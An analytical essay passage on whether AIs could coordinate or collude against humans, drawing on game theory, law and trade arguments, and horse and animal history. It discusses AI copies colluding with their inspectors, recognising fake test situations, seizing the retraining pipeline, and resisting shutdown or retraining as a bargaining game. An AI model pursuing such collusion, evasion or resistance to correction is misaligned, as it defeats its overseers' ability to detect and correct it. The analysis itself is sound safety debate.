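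AIs with different owners would find it even harder to coordinate. A company has commercial reasons to keep its model's weights from rivals, but it can inspect the weights itself, run the model on thousands of invented situations and read its messages. A rival's AI can usually do none of this. Any method that let one AI verify another's intentions would also help people check whether their own AI is plotting, and they would have better access to it. Critics of takeover scenarios therefore argue that trust among AIs and human oversight of AIs are likely to advance together.

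This is a good argument as long as people understand the methods and control the machines. It is weaker if AIs discover a method first and keep it to themselves. It also assumes that the inspectors are on the owner's side. If a company uses copies of a model to inspect that model, the copies may collude with it.

### Merging goals

Two parties can know exactly what they would gain from a deal and still fail to make it, because neither can hold the other to it. Suppose AI A would beat AI B in a war with 80% probability, and war would damage both. They could avoid fighting by drawing lots with the same odds. But if A lost the draw, it could attack anyway. That would raise B's overall chance of losing everything from 80% to 96% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), so B has good reason to refuse.

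The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way round this in *trade or merge?* (2008), using an analogy with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but managers and staff may pursue their own interests at the merged firm's expense. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their aims, then giving it all their information and property. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running.

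If each AI's aims are described by a utility function, the successor maximises U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B, where w is the weight on A's aims. Suppose the two AIs control a region. Devoting all of it to A's aims would give A a utility of 10 and B zero, and devoting it all to B's aims would do the reverse. A mixed plan would give each AI 7. With equal weights, the mixed plan scores 7 and the other two score 5, so the successor chooses the mixed plan. But if w is above 0.7, the successor devotes the whole region to A's aims.

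So A and B still have to bargain, but over the weight each gets instead of the region. They also have to agree on units for their scores. If A multiplied all its scores by ten, its own choices would stay the same, but a successor with equal weights would give A the whole region. Each AI would therefore have reason to exaggerate how much it cared.

Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single system, which is very close to the claim that Hanson found implausible in 2022. Dai returned to the idea in 2019 and also argued that AIs could coordinate much more easily than people, for example by jointly building such a successor. Hanson replied that other factors also affect coordination, and that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. Large families and small political parties provide plenty of examples. Dai answered that most of the difficulty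 of coordinating in the real world seemed to him to come from differences in values. He also expected designers or competition to produce a far wider range of minds than evolution had, including some much better at coordination.

A more basic objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to average. A language model's tendencies are spread across its weights, and nobody has found a separate list of aims that an engineer could copy out. Dai answered that AIs could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor to carry it out. But they would have to make sure that the successor they trained had the agreed aims, which is the alignment problem that AI companies have yet to solve. An AI that merged too early might hand everything it had to a successor that shared neither original AI's aims. I therefore expect merging to come late, if at all, and to be of little use to the first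 AIs capable of a serious plot.

Dai also noted in 2019 that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't, since their successor can't do both. He worried that AIs that were safe in this way might lose out to rivals that could merge. But this also helps anyone trying to prevent a coalition, because AIs that accept correction are poor partners for those that don't.

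### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI may be able to cooperate without proofs or a successor. Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that such copies could greatly reduce coordination costs even if the AI had no explicit utility function. His example was a set of copies that all served the same person. Coordination of this kind, on a human's behalf, could make one company or government very powerful without any revolt by the AIs.

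Now put two copies in the prisoner's dilemma above. They can't communicate, but each knows that the other reasons in much the same way. Suppose a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and thinks they will choose alike with probability p. If it cooperates, it expects 3p, since it gets 3 when the other cooperates too and nothing otherwise. If it defects, it expects p + 5(1 − p), because it gets 1 when the other also defects and 5 when the other cooperates. Cooperating is better when

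3p > p + 5(1 − p), which means p > 5/7, or about 71%.

At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. So the copies don't have to be identical for cooperating to be the better choice, but a moderate resemblance isn't enough.

Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, reject this reasoning. They hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Let q be the probability that the other copy cooperates, whatever this one does. Defecting then yields 5q + (1 − q) and cooperating yields 3q, so defecting is better by 1 + q for every value of q. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates as well as what it causes, accept the calculation with p. So do supporters of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop, when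 the copies run the same decision procedure. On their view, the procedure has one output, and both copies act on it.

The dispute matters less in Tennenholtz's game, because submitting a different program causes the opponent's program to defect. A causal decision theorist therefore has reason to submit the cooperative one.

The same threshold of 5/7, or about 71%, applies to reading code in a simple case. Suppose your opponent cooperates only if it judges that your program will cooperate, and its judgement is right with probability r. A cooperative program then earns 3r on average and a defecting one earns r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating earns more when r is above 5/7. The accuracy of 84 to 88% that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured would be enough, but a program designed to deceive might push accuracy below 71%.

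Agents that are not exact copies might still be able to cooperate if they know how similar they are. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues explored this in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) because they thought full access to another agent's code or weights would often be unrealistic. In their games, each agent sees a single number for how similar the other is and uses it to decide what to do. AIs from the same model family would be natural candidates for this kind of cooperation. But the number has to reflect how the agents act when they must choose whether to cooperate. Two agents with nearly identical weights may act very differently if one has instructions to report suspicious messages.

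Nobody knows which decision theory future AIs will follow, and training may give them habits that fit none. Duclaux and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that ended their own runs in 2026 to get information for others, which looks irrational for a self-interested player.

Whether copies face a dilemma depends on what they want. If every copy wants the same outcome for the world, such as the most paperclips possible, none can gain at another's expense, so none is tempted to defect. That changes if each copy wants to keep itself running, or if they serve rival users. For example, copies representing the buyer and seller of a house have nothing to gain by cooperating on the price. They could conspire only to get something else they both wanted, at the expense of both users.

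### The logistics of a plot

Kokotajlo asked people to imagine AI as billions of computer copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that worked for people around the world and came to think it would be better if they, the copies, were in charge. A sceptic answered that the copies would not decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself is not trivial, and that most of them would probably end up working with whichever humans had made them or knew them best.

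Another critic makes the same complaint about talk of "the AI" launching a coup, because a billion copies of a model are a billion agents. Like human plotters, they would have to organise, evade detection and hold on to power afterwards. Many might have no memory of earlier conversations and might be able to communicate only through systems that the developer can read. AIs might also find it harder than people do to punish traitors. Human traitors have bodies, which makes it difficult for them to hide, but a program that could copy itself to another computer might be very hard to find.

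Large plots are hard to keep secret because they need many messages, and any message could expose them. If each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a plot that needs 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Copies that could guess each other's plans would need fewer messages, which is an advantage over human conspirators. But they would also have to guess when to start, and each would see only its own small part of the world. A copy that mistook an event for the signal would act alone and give the plot away.

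The usual reply is that software lets one decision take effect everywhere. An engineer can retrain a model once and send the new weights to every computer that runs it, which no general can do with an army. An AI that controlled this process wouldn't have to persuade a billion copies. But the developer controls the process at first, so the AI would have to seize or corrupt it, probably with only the few copies that worked on training. The security of the process may matter more than how well the other copies could coordinate.

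The similarity between copies also helps overseers. Human conspirators differ, so police learn only a little about the rest by catching one. If a developer puts one copy in a convincing fake situation and it tries to join a plot, the developer learns something about every copy with the same weights and can retrain or withdraw them all. The copies' best defence would be to recognise the fake, and if one could, the others probably could too.

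## Whether law and trade would keep AIs and humans on the same side

Hanson's positive case against an AI coalition rests on traders usually having a court to turn to, while plotters have to trust each other without one. If AIs could get most of what they wanted by working, buying and selling, under laws they also needed for protection from each other, few would gain by gambling on a plot. The strength-based model of alliances leaves out this alternative, because its parties only divide a prize and never produce anything together.

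### Employees, immigrants and retirees

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson imagined a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm could do more damage before its investors cut it off, but Hanson thought that owners already had adequate defences against coups by human managers, and that liability insurance would compensate bystanders. Insurance is a reasonable way to handle AIs that go wrong one at a time, but insurers depend on their customers not all having accidents at once, and a revolt by a coalition of AIs would cause many losses at the same time.

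In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson rejected the idea that very clever AIs would be especially hard to keep loyal. Economists speak of an agency problem when someone hires an agent whose interests differ from their own. Hanson said the literature doesn't find that these problems are worse when the agent is smart. He expected the first AIs to fit into the existing world because people would build them to serve human ends. He granted that later AIs might drift far from those ends, but said human descendants might too.

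The agency literature is about people hiring people, such as patients choosing surgeons, where courts and rival surgeons constrain the surgeon. It offers less guidance about an agent that can outwit both the client and the court.

Hanson proposed relying on law to keep the peace if values drift. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he wrote that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid and short-lived ones, which he compared to wanting dim and sickly immigrants. While robots are about as capable as people, he argued, people should want able, law-abiding robots to trade with. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like retirees choosing a foreign country to live in, with few skills to sell and a need for neighbours who respect their savings. Hanson thought people could prosper if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among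 themselves" as they use with people.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson explained why robots might honour old retirement and bequest contracts. Later generations would hesitate to break them, because that might begin to unravel contract law, on which much of their own society would depend. He therefore recommended enforcing such contracts strictly and consistently now, though he accepted that this would not work in every scenario.

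A reader of the 2009 post asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law would not give them other good values too. The question is fair, and Hanson's argument holds up only if AIs would obey the law out of self-interest, which requires that cheating people would leave an AI worse off in its dealings with other AIs.

### When cheating the weak costs trust among the strong

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that law and trade would not keep AIs and humans on the same side in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that humans respect each other's property but never extended property rights to the dodo. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't think the man is a thief. Two AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's property and still take everything people own. They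 also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They argue that the human residents would eventually stop obeying the mice, though nobody could predict exactly when.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, examined Hanson's claim more sympathetically in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to take the side of anyone others try to dominate. Members might gain by breaking this commitment to rob a weak minority, but they would have to recruit a majority before anyone reported them. Robbing one minority would also show that it can be done, so many in the majority would have to fear being in the next minority to be robbed. Neither deterrent depends on kindness, so both might work on AIs.

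A simple calculation shows how strong the second deterrent could be. Suppose people own a share h of all property, and n equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs rob people and divide the loot equally, each AI's holding rises from (1 − h)/n to 1/n. But suppose the precedent also gives each AI an extra risk r of losing everything later. An AI then expects to end up worse off if

(1 − r)/n < (1 − h)/n, which means r > h.

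If people own 3% of everything, a 4% risk of having its own property taken next is enough to deter a self-interested AI from seizing theirs. If they own 90%, the risk would have to exceed 90%. The calculation leaves out lost trade and the resources lost in a fight, both of which would make seizure less attractive.

This helps explain why the analogies with retirees and mice lead to such different conclusions. Hanson's retirees own a small part of a vast economy, while the mice own most of their city. The danger would be greatest if AIs became strong while people still owned nearly everything, and AIs probably would become strong before they owned much.

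The deterrent also depends on who feels threatened. People who see a farmer take eggs don't worry that he will rob them next, because the line between people and hens is clear. Grace makes the same point about AIs. If everyone sees humans as a special case, robbing them sets no precedent, and r is close to zero. Similarly, states that broke their treaties with native peoples still made treaties with each other. A clear line between AIs and humans also makes recruitment easier, because it gives the AIs the focal point that Kokotajlo described.

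Grace thinks people would be safer if there were many kinds of robot, including mixtures of robot and human, and if humans and robots traded and formed friendships with each other. She warns against separate laws for the two groups. Hanson similarly advised making less of the distinction between "them" and "us". Unequal strength among the AIs might also help, since the weakest would fear being the next target after humans.

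Yudkowsky and Soares are also doubtful because they expect AIs to be able to inspect each other's minds, or to redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. AIs would then not have to judge each other by their records. If one AI, A, could prove to another, B, that it would never rob B, then A could rob people without alarming B. Better tools for reading neural networks would help people catch AIs that plot against them, but might also free AIs from having to care about their reputations.

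### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also look to law, but they start from AIs that are already misaligned. Salib is a legal scholar and Goldstein a philosopher. They argue that present law sets such AIs and people against each other, and they represent the conflict as a game with two players:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
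| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this game, attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side. Attacks by humans include switching an AI off or retraining it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

The incentives come from ownership. A company owns its AI and all the AI's work, so the company gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Threatening to punish it does little good, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe, since people could withdraw the promise later. A peace treaty would not solve the problem either, because if one side broke it and won, nobody could enforce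 it against the winner.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make deals small enough for courts to enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and a side that attacked the other would lose all future deals.

The table shows how much trade this would take. Suppose trade adds T to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 and keeping the peace with one yields 3,000 + T, so peace is the better response only if T is above 2,000. Even then, each side should attack if it expects to be attacked. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. If T is 2,500, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more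 than two-thirds likely to do so. If T is 4,000, the threshold falls to one third. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could also provide some of this confidence by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Critics object that the model treats humanity and AIs as single players. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker if they could coordinate, and that the first human-level AI might draw investment away from rivals. Both are possible, but treating AIs as one player assumes the coalition that Hanson doubts. With many separate AIs, contract rights might do more good than they do in the model. An AI with savings and paying customers would lose them if other AIs started a war, so it would have a reason to report their plans.

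Humans do not act as a single group either. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets most of the benefit from shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. One reckless company could therefore end a peace that suited the rest of humanity.

Rights would also make some plots easier, because an AI that can sell its work to a hospital can use the money to rent servers or pay another AI. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous. They add that a capable AI could gather resources without rights, by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. Still, an AI with its own bank account is closer to one of Hanson's immigrants than to the employee in his taxi firm.

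### What people would have to sell

All this depends on people having something that AIs want to buy. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argued that poor communication prevents this trade, not the ants' weakness. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Grace guessed that such a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also look for leaks in pipes and mend things in places people can't reach. People can't take these services by force, and they can't explain the job to an ant or promise to pay it, whereas AIs and people can talk to each other.

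Grace conceded that the comparison also fails because ants can do things that people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything that people can. Yudkowsky focused on this difference in his reply, arguing that for any job a human can do, some technology can do it with fewer resources. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use humans to generate electricity. Real machines could pay people to pedal generators, and some would accept, but this would be a poor way to make electricity.

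Economists' usual answer is comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein rely on it. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 units of research or service 50 servers in an hour, while a person can service 20 servers in an hour. If the AI serviced those 20 servers itself, it would give up 400 units of research. It therefore gains by paying the person anything less than that to do the job, even though it is better at the job.

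Now suppose the AI can build a robot that services the 20 servers for 5 units. It will then pay a person no more than 5. If a person needs 10 units' worth of food, land and energy to live, they can't survive on that wage, even though comparative advantage guarantees that there is still something worth exchanging. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs were short of something people need to survive, such as energy, keeping people alive could use more resources than the AIs gained from it. Trade is therefore a good reason for peace while robots are scarce or expensive. After that, people would have to live on what they own, like Hanson's retirees.

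### Why bargains might fail

People could still offer to divide resources with AIs instead of fighting. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side's expected share from war would be 40%, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than that.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives several reasons why AIs and humans might fight anyway. The two sides might disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and no such war has happened before. People might also be too sure that AIs will stay docile to think of bargaining with them.

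Rapid shifts in power are harder to deal with, because they can cause war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose people would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only 10% from next year on, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of annual output. If people fight now, they can expect 48% of the original output every year. If they wait, the AIs could expect 72% from a later war, so from then on they would leave people at most 28%. Even if the AIs handed over everything in the first year, people who waited would get at most 3.8 years' worth of output over eleven years, compared with an expected 5.3 from fighting at once. Both sides would do better with a permanent equal split than with war, but nobody could make the AIs keep to it once they were stronger.

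Some disputes are about bargaining power itself. An AI that agrees to an off switch loses the strength that made people bargain with it, while an AI that is allowed to improve itself gains strength for the next round of bargaining. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue.

He also worries that a small conflict could become a total war. Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at a river, sparing civilians or not using gas. Such limits work as focal points, which usually require some symmetry between the two sides. AIs may have no civilians to spare and no territory of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

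Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, perhaps by giving AIs a state in Antarctica. The border might help contain a war, but it would draw the clear line between AIs and people that Grace wanted to avoid. He also proposes giving AIs rights within existing countries so that they identify with those countries instead of with other AIs, which fits her advice much better. Finally, he recommends building AIs that think very differently from one another, which would make it harder for them to act together.

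Shifts in power could also give AIs a use for law. If one AI were growing much faster than the rest, the others might want to keep a law that restrained it.

### When law would divide the AIs

Law could split a potential coalition of AIs against humans if enough powerful AIs expected to need the law's protection. This is most likely if there are many AIs of unequal strength that cannot read each other's minds and that hold property on the same terms as people. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same company, for example, cancelling the humans' shares would make the AI shareholders worry about their own. Law would do little to stop a single AI stronger than everyone else combined, or a set of copies that all wanted the same thing and had no reason to fear each other.

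Even AIs that never broke a contract could ruin people by changing the rules. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined trillions of AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires, and also suggested that inflation could wipe out human savings. Some AIs would oppose inflation because it would hurt any AI that held cash, but removing the oxygen would hurt only humans and other living things. A shared law protects people best against harms that some AIs would also suffer. Against other harms, people would need a veto or some other power of their own.

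Current law gives AIs no such stake. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI as the property of the company that made it, with neither rights nor duties. An AI that faithfully serves its owner has a reason to defend the owner's property, but a misaligned AI owns nothing that it could lose if taking property from humans set a precedent.

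## How horses, other animals and people coordinate

Hanson and Kokotajlo agreed that horses are bad at coordinating, but neither offered evidence. Biologists have found that free-living horses are good at staying, moving and fleeing together. There is much less evidence that horses join forces against an opponent.

### What horses do together

Most free-living horses belong to a band of one or sometimes two stallions, several mares and their young. *The Social and Reproductive Challenges Faced by Free-Roaming Horse (Equus caballus) Stallions*, a research review by Górecka-Bruzda, Jaworska and Stanley (2023), reports that mares may stay together for most of their lives, even after their stallion dies, and that some stallions keep a band for over ten years. Mares seem to benefit from each other's company. Live Science's *Female Wild Horses Stick Together* reports that Elissa Cameron and two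 colleagues scored 56 wild mares in New Zealand on how sociable they were with other mares, and that the more sociable ones had more foals.

A horse band may move without a consistent leader, although people often assume that a stallion or an old mare leads it. In *Is Leadership a Reliable Concept in Animals?*, Bourjade, Thierry and colleagues (2015) studied 85 group movements in two families of Przewalski's horses, a wild relative of the domestic horse. The families had 12 and 6 members. No horse consistently set off first, walked in front or got the others to follow faster. In the 20 minutes before a departure, about three horses on average showed signs of wanting to go, such as moving to the edge of the group. Several members thus seem to share the decision, at least in these two families.

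Horses coordinate most closely when they flee. *Observations on Anti-Predator Defense Behavior in Feral Horses in Venezuela* (Rees and Kieson, 2026) analysed 77 alarms in a population of about 140 horses on a ranch where pumas kill foals. When one horse raised its head sharply at a possible threat, the rest of its band usually bunched together. If the stallion turned to run, they all ran, and sometimes other bands joined in until the whole herd was galloping. These stampedes covered two to five kilometres, with no collisions and no fixed leader. Fast two- and three-year-olds usually ran in front, but they changed direction only after the mass of older horses behind them did.

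Fleeing together helped the horses evade riders, but it didn't stop people from fencing them in. The sight of a single mounted cowhand usually set off a stampede. When riders drove horses and cattle towards the pens, the experienced horses swerved aside in time. But ranchers had fenced in about 300 of these horses in the 1920s and taken half of them to breed working horses. In 1990 they confined the rest to a smaller enclosure.

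Bands also gather in larger societies. For *Aerial drone observations identified a multilevel society in feral horses* (2021), Maeda, Ochi and colleagues photographed 126 horses, not counting new foals, on a Portuguese mountain every half hour during the breeding season. They found 21 bands with mares, which averaged about five horses each, as well as two all-male groups and five solitary males. The bands were probably seeking each other out rather than just gathering where the grass was good. They stood closer together than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, in which the researchers moved each band's daily timetable by up to half an hour but left its route unchanged.

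Large bands tended to be in the middle of the herd and all-male groups at the edge. Maeda and colleagues suggest that bands gather for protection against unattached males, who harass mares and try to take over bands. If so, the herd is a loose defensive coalition against other horses.

Herds can be larger than this. *Fine-scale collective movements reveal present, past and future dynamics* (Ozogány, Kerekes and colleagues, 2023) describes 278 Przewalski's horses filmed in Hungary as they moved in one compact herd of 31 bands plus 40 unattached males. Bands whose stallions were brothers stayed closer together. Mares from different bands were more likely to end up in the same band later if they moved alike.

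Biologists disagree about whether stallions form true alliances. *Alliances and reproductive success in Camargue stallions* (Feh, 1999) studied a herd in the wetlands of southern France. Most high-ranking stallions kept their mares without a partner, but some low-ranking ones paired up, occasionally for life. When a rival approached, they confronted him together, or one stayed with the mares while the other faced him. The junior partner fought outsiders more than twice as often as the senior one. In return, he fathered almost a quarter of the group's foals, more than low-ranking stallions fathered by mating in secret. The partners were no more closely related to each other than to other stallions, so helping a relative doesn't explain the alliance.

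*Tests for cooperative behaviour between stallions* (Linklater and Cameron, 2000) found almost the opposite in New Zealand. Nine bands with several stallions reproduced less successfully than 18 bands with one. Dominant stallions were more aggressive towards subordinates who did more to defend the mares, and those subordinates mated less. Linklater and Cameron concluded that the extra stallions might be more like parasites than partners. The two populations may differ, but even the alliances Feh described were pairs of stallions opposing other stallions.

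### Animals that gang up

Chimpanzees are better at combining against an opponent. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* found that males who spend more time together in small parties are more likely to join in attacking a third chimpanzee. Whole groups also fight their neighbours. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees of Uganda killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, and in 2009 they expanded their territory by 22%, into land where many of the victims had lived. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The trees were not bearing more fruit, so the likely causes are the extra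 land and the weaker neighbours.

The Ngogo chimpanzees later turned on each other. Several males who may have linked the two halves of the group died in 2014, and by 2018 the group had split. The western half then killed at least 24 members of the other half, including 17 infants, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026). Some of the killers had been friendly with their victims for decades. The two sides had no differences in language, religion or ancestry to fight over, but the chimpanzees had changed whom they spent time with.

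This counts against the view that AIs would side with each other because they are alike. Chimpanzees are alike too, and their most dangerous enemies, apart from people, are often other chimpanzees. If AIs' loyalties also followed their daily contacts, an AI that worked mostly with people might side with people. But AIs may not resemble chimpanzees in this way.

Mobbing, in which prey animals harass a predator together, is closer to an alliance against a more powerful kind of creature. Small birds often mob perched owls, for example. *A cross-taxonomic explanatory framework for mobbing behavior* (Carlson and Slabbekoorn, 2025) reviews when mobbing benefits the prey. It works best against predators that rely on surprise, because they have little reason to stay once they have been noticed. It works badly if the predator is already attacking or if another will soon take its place. Animals that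 would lose a nest or territory by leaving have the most reason to stay and fight.

Mobbing also avoids much of the collective action problem. A parent with a nest nearby often starts the mob because it has the most to lose, and those who join later run less risk. *Game theory in biology* points out that joiners are often birds of other species, so they are probably not counting on the favour being returned. Birds can therefore form a mob without trusting or resembling one another, as long as they share an enemy and one of them has a strong reason to go first.

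By these standards, wild horses were right to run from human hunters. The hunters were already attacking, they had weapons that killed from a distance, and others could take their place. Horses also had no nests to defend and could usually outrun a person.

### What people add

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that people differ from other apes in their capacity for shared intentions. Two people can have a goal that they both think of as "ours", and each can keep track of what the other has to do. In a 2006 experiment, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult play games and solve problems with toddlers and with young chimpanzees. When the adult stopped partway through, the children often tried to get the adult to start again, but the chimpanzees never did.

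The primatologist Christophe Boesch thinks Tomasello underrates chimpanzees. He watched them hunt monkeys in Ivory Coast, where some seemed to drive the prey while others blocked its escape or waited in ambush. Tomasello replies that each chimpanzee may just be taking the best position still free. Whoever is right, language lets people coordinate much better than chimpanzees can. People can agree to meet at a river crossing next spring and decide what to do if somebody doesn't come.

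People also enforce rules on strangers. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), many onlookers gave up some of their own money to penalise one stranger for treating another unfairly. In a similar study by Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012), chimpanzees often punished a thief who took their own food, but not one who took another chimpanzee's.

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many foraging societies have no chiefs because ordinary members enforce rules by uniting against any man who tries to dominate them. They begin with gossip and ridicule. If that fails, they may ignore his orders, move away from him or, in rare cases, kill him. Richard Lee, another anthropologist, recorded such a killing among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A community ambushed a man who had killed three people, and all the men shot him with poisoned arrows.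 After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing the body with spears, so everyone shared responsibility for his death.

The coalitions Boehm describes form against anyone who is becoming too powerful, even a neighbour or cousin. AIs that behaved this way might act against the strongest AI before they acted against people. People could also form such a coalition against an AI if they noticed its growing power in time.

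Gossip and ridicule work in a band of a few dozen people who all know each other. Larger societies rely on institutions such as courts, tax offices and armies, in which strangers can cooperate because each knows what the other's job requires. In a 2018 analysis of 414 societies from the past 10,000 years, Peter Turchin and colleagues found that population, territory, layers of government, writing and money tended to grow together. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. Today it has about 200, including India and China, which each have over 1.4 billion people.

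Kokotajlo expected this trend to continue with AI, and it may. Human brains have not grown over those 10,000 years, so the growth in cooperation must have come from better institutions and technology. AIs could copy or improve on these much faster than people invented them. But better institutions, like better contracts, could bind AIs to people as well as to each other, so the trend is weak evidence that AIs would ally against people. Much of the growth also came from conquest, which made people obey the same ruler without giving them a share of the gains. The trend has also reversed at times. For example, the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, mainly because empires broke up.

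### How horses became redundant

People had domesticated horses by about 3500 BC, and perhaps much earlier. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses the horse's later history as a warning about AI in a working paper on its obsolescence. For the first three or four thousand years, people wanted horses mainly for war. During the Middle Ages, horses became the main draught animals on farms. Railways later replaced them on long journeys, but the economy grew so much that people needed more horses than ever for short ones. Predictions that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete were wrong for a long time.

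The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at over 25 million in about 1920. By then, machines could do almost anything a horse could, but farmers still needed better roads, combine harvesters and trucks to manage without horses. By 1970 only about 3 million were left, a fall of 88%, or about 4% a year. Few working horses live past 25, so owners could bring about most of this decline just by breeding fewer foals, though they also sent many horses to slaughter.

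Nobody had to plan this, because horses and mules had been eating the produce of about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land for something else. Lowenstein points out that people like horses and still keep many as pets, but didn't like them enough to keep using so much land to feed them. He expects AIs with their own goals to be under similar pressure to take resources that people need, even if they aren't hostile to people.

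Lowenstein also argues that competition among AIs would not protect people, and the history of farming supports him. A farmer who kept a full team of horses out of affection had higher costs than a neighbour with a tractor, so competition between farmers made it harder to be kind to horses. This is a serious problem for Hanson's view that competition limits harm.

The main weakness of this argument is that horses owned nothing. If they had owned the farms, tractors would have made them rich, and they could have paid for their own feed. People now own nearly everything, so they would be more like Hanson's retirees than like horses as long as they kept their property. For the comparison to hold, Lowenstein would need to explain how people would lose it.

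### Whether a strike would have helped

Kokotajlo told Hanson that even in the 1900s horses could have gone on strike for better conditions, but weren't smart enough. Something like a horse strike had already happened in North America in the autumn of 1872, when influenza spread among horses from the Toronto area across most of the continent. Cities came close to a standstill. Streetcars stopped running and men pulled carts. When a great fire broke out in Boston that November, firemen had to drag some of their engines by hand.

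So horses would have had a great deal of power if they had been able to use it. But besides stopping work together, strikers have to want something, tell their employer what it is and promise to return to work if they get it. A horse can refuse to pull a cart, but it can't offer to pull it tomorrow in exchange for a guaranteed supply of hay.

Even horses that could bargain would have had a problem with timing. Their labour was most valuable in the decades before 1920, when earlier predictions that they would become obsolete had repeatedly failed. After 1920, a strike would mostly have led people to buy tractors. To survive in large numbers, horses would have needed to foresee the tractor and win a lasting right to land while people still needed them. They could have won that right by acting together, but people would have had to honour it for generations after they stopped needing horses,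 which would have depended on law or on the horses' continuing power.

For people who expect AI to replace their labour, the most useful lesson of the horse's history is that they would get better terms by bargaining early. A share in the ownership of the machines would be worth more to them than a promise of jobs.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Horses differ from people in both intelligence and coordination, so we can't tell from their defeat which difference mattered more. Tens of thousands of honeybees can build a nest, gather food and attack an intruder together, yet beekeepers still take their honey, which suggests that coordination alone is not enough to resist people. Similarly, having 200 companions wouldn't help a horse escape much sooner if it couldn't understand what a gate is for. People would not be so helpless against AIs of roughly human ability, but they might be if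 AIs surpassed them by as much as people surpass horses.

AIs resemble horses in that people shaped both to serve them. People bred horses for work and tameness over thousands of years, and each horse served a particular owner. Owners castrated most males to make them easier to handle and usually kept stallions apart from other horses. An AI company likewise trains its models to be useful and can limit their contact by deciding which agents may exchange messages. Seen this way, the history supports Hanson, because the animals that people bred to serve them never united against them. The support is modest because an AI developer, unlike a horse breeder, may not stay smarter than what it creates.

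Being depended on doesn't by itself give a group power. American cities depended on horses in 1900, but the horses had no say in how people treated them. AIs today depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and people, unlike horses, can understand this and threaten to withdraw their help. That advantage would shrink if robots could run power stations and chip factories.

The comparison with horses fits worst on communication, as the one with Grace's ants did, because people and AIs can talk to each other. But a shared language also means AIs could control people in ways that riders never could control horses, by lying to them and setting them against each other.

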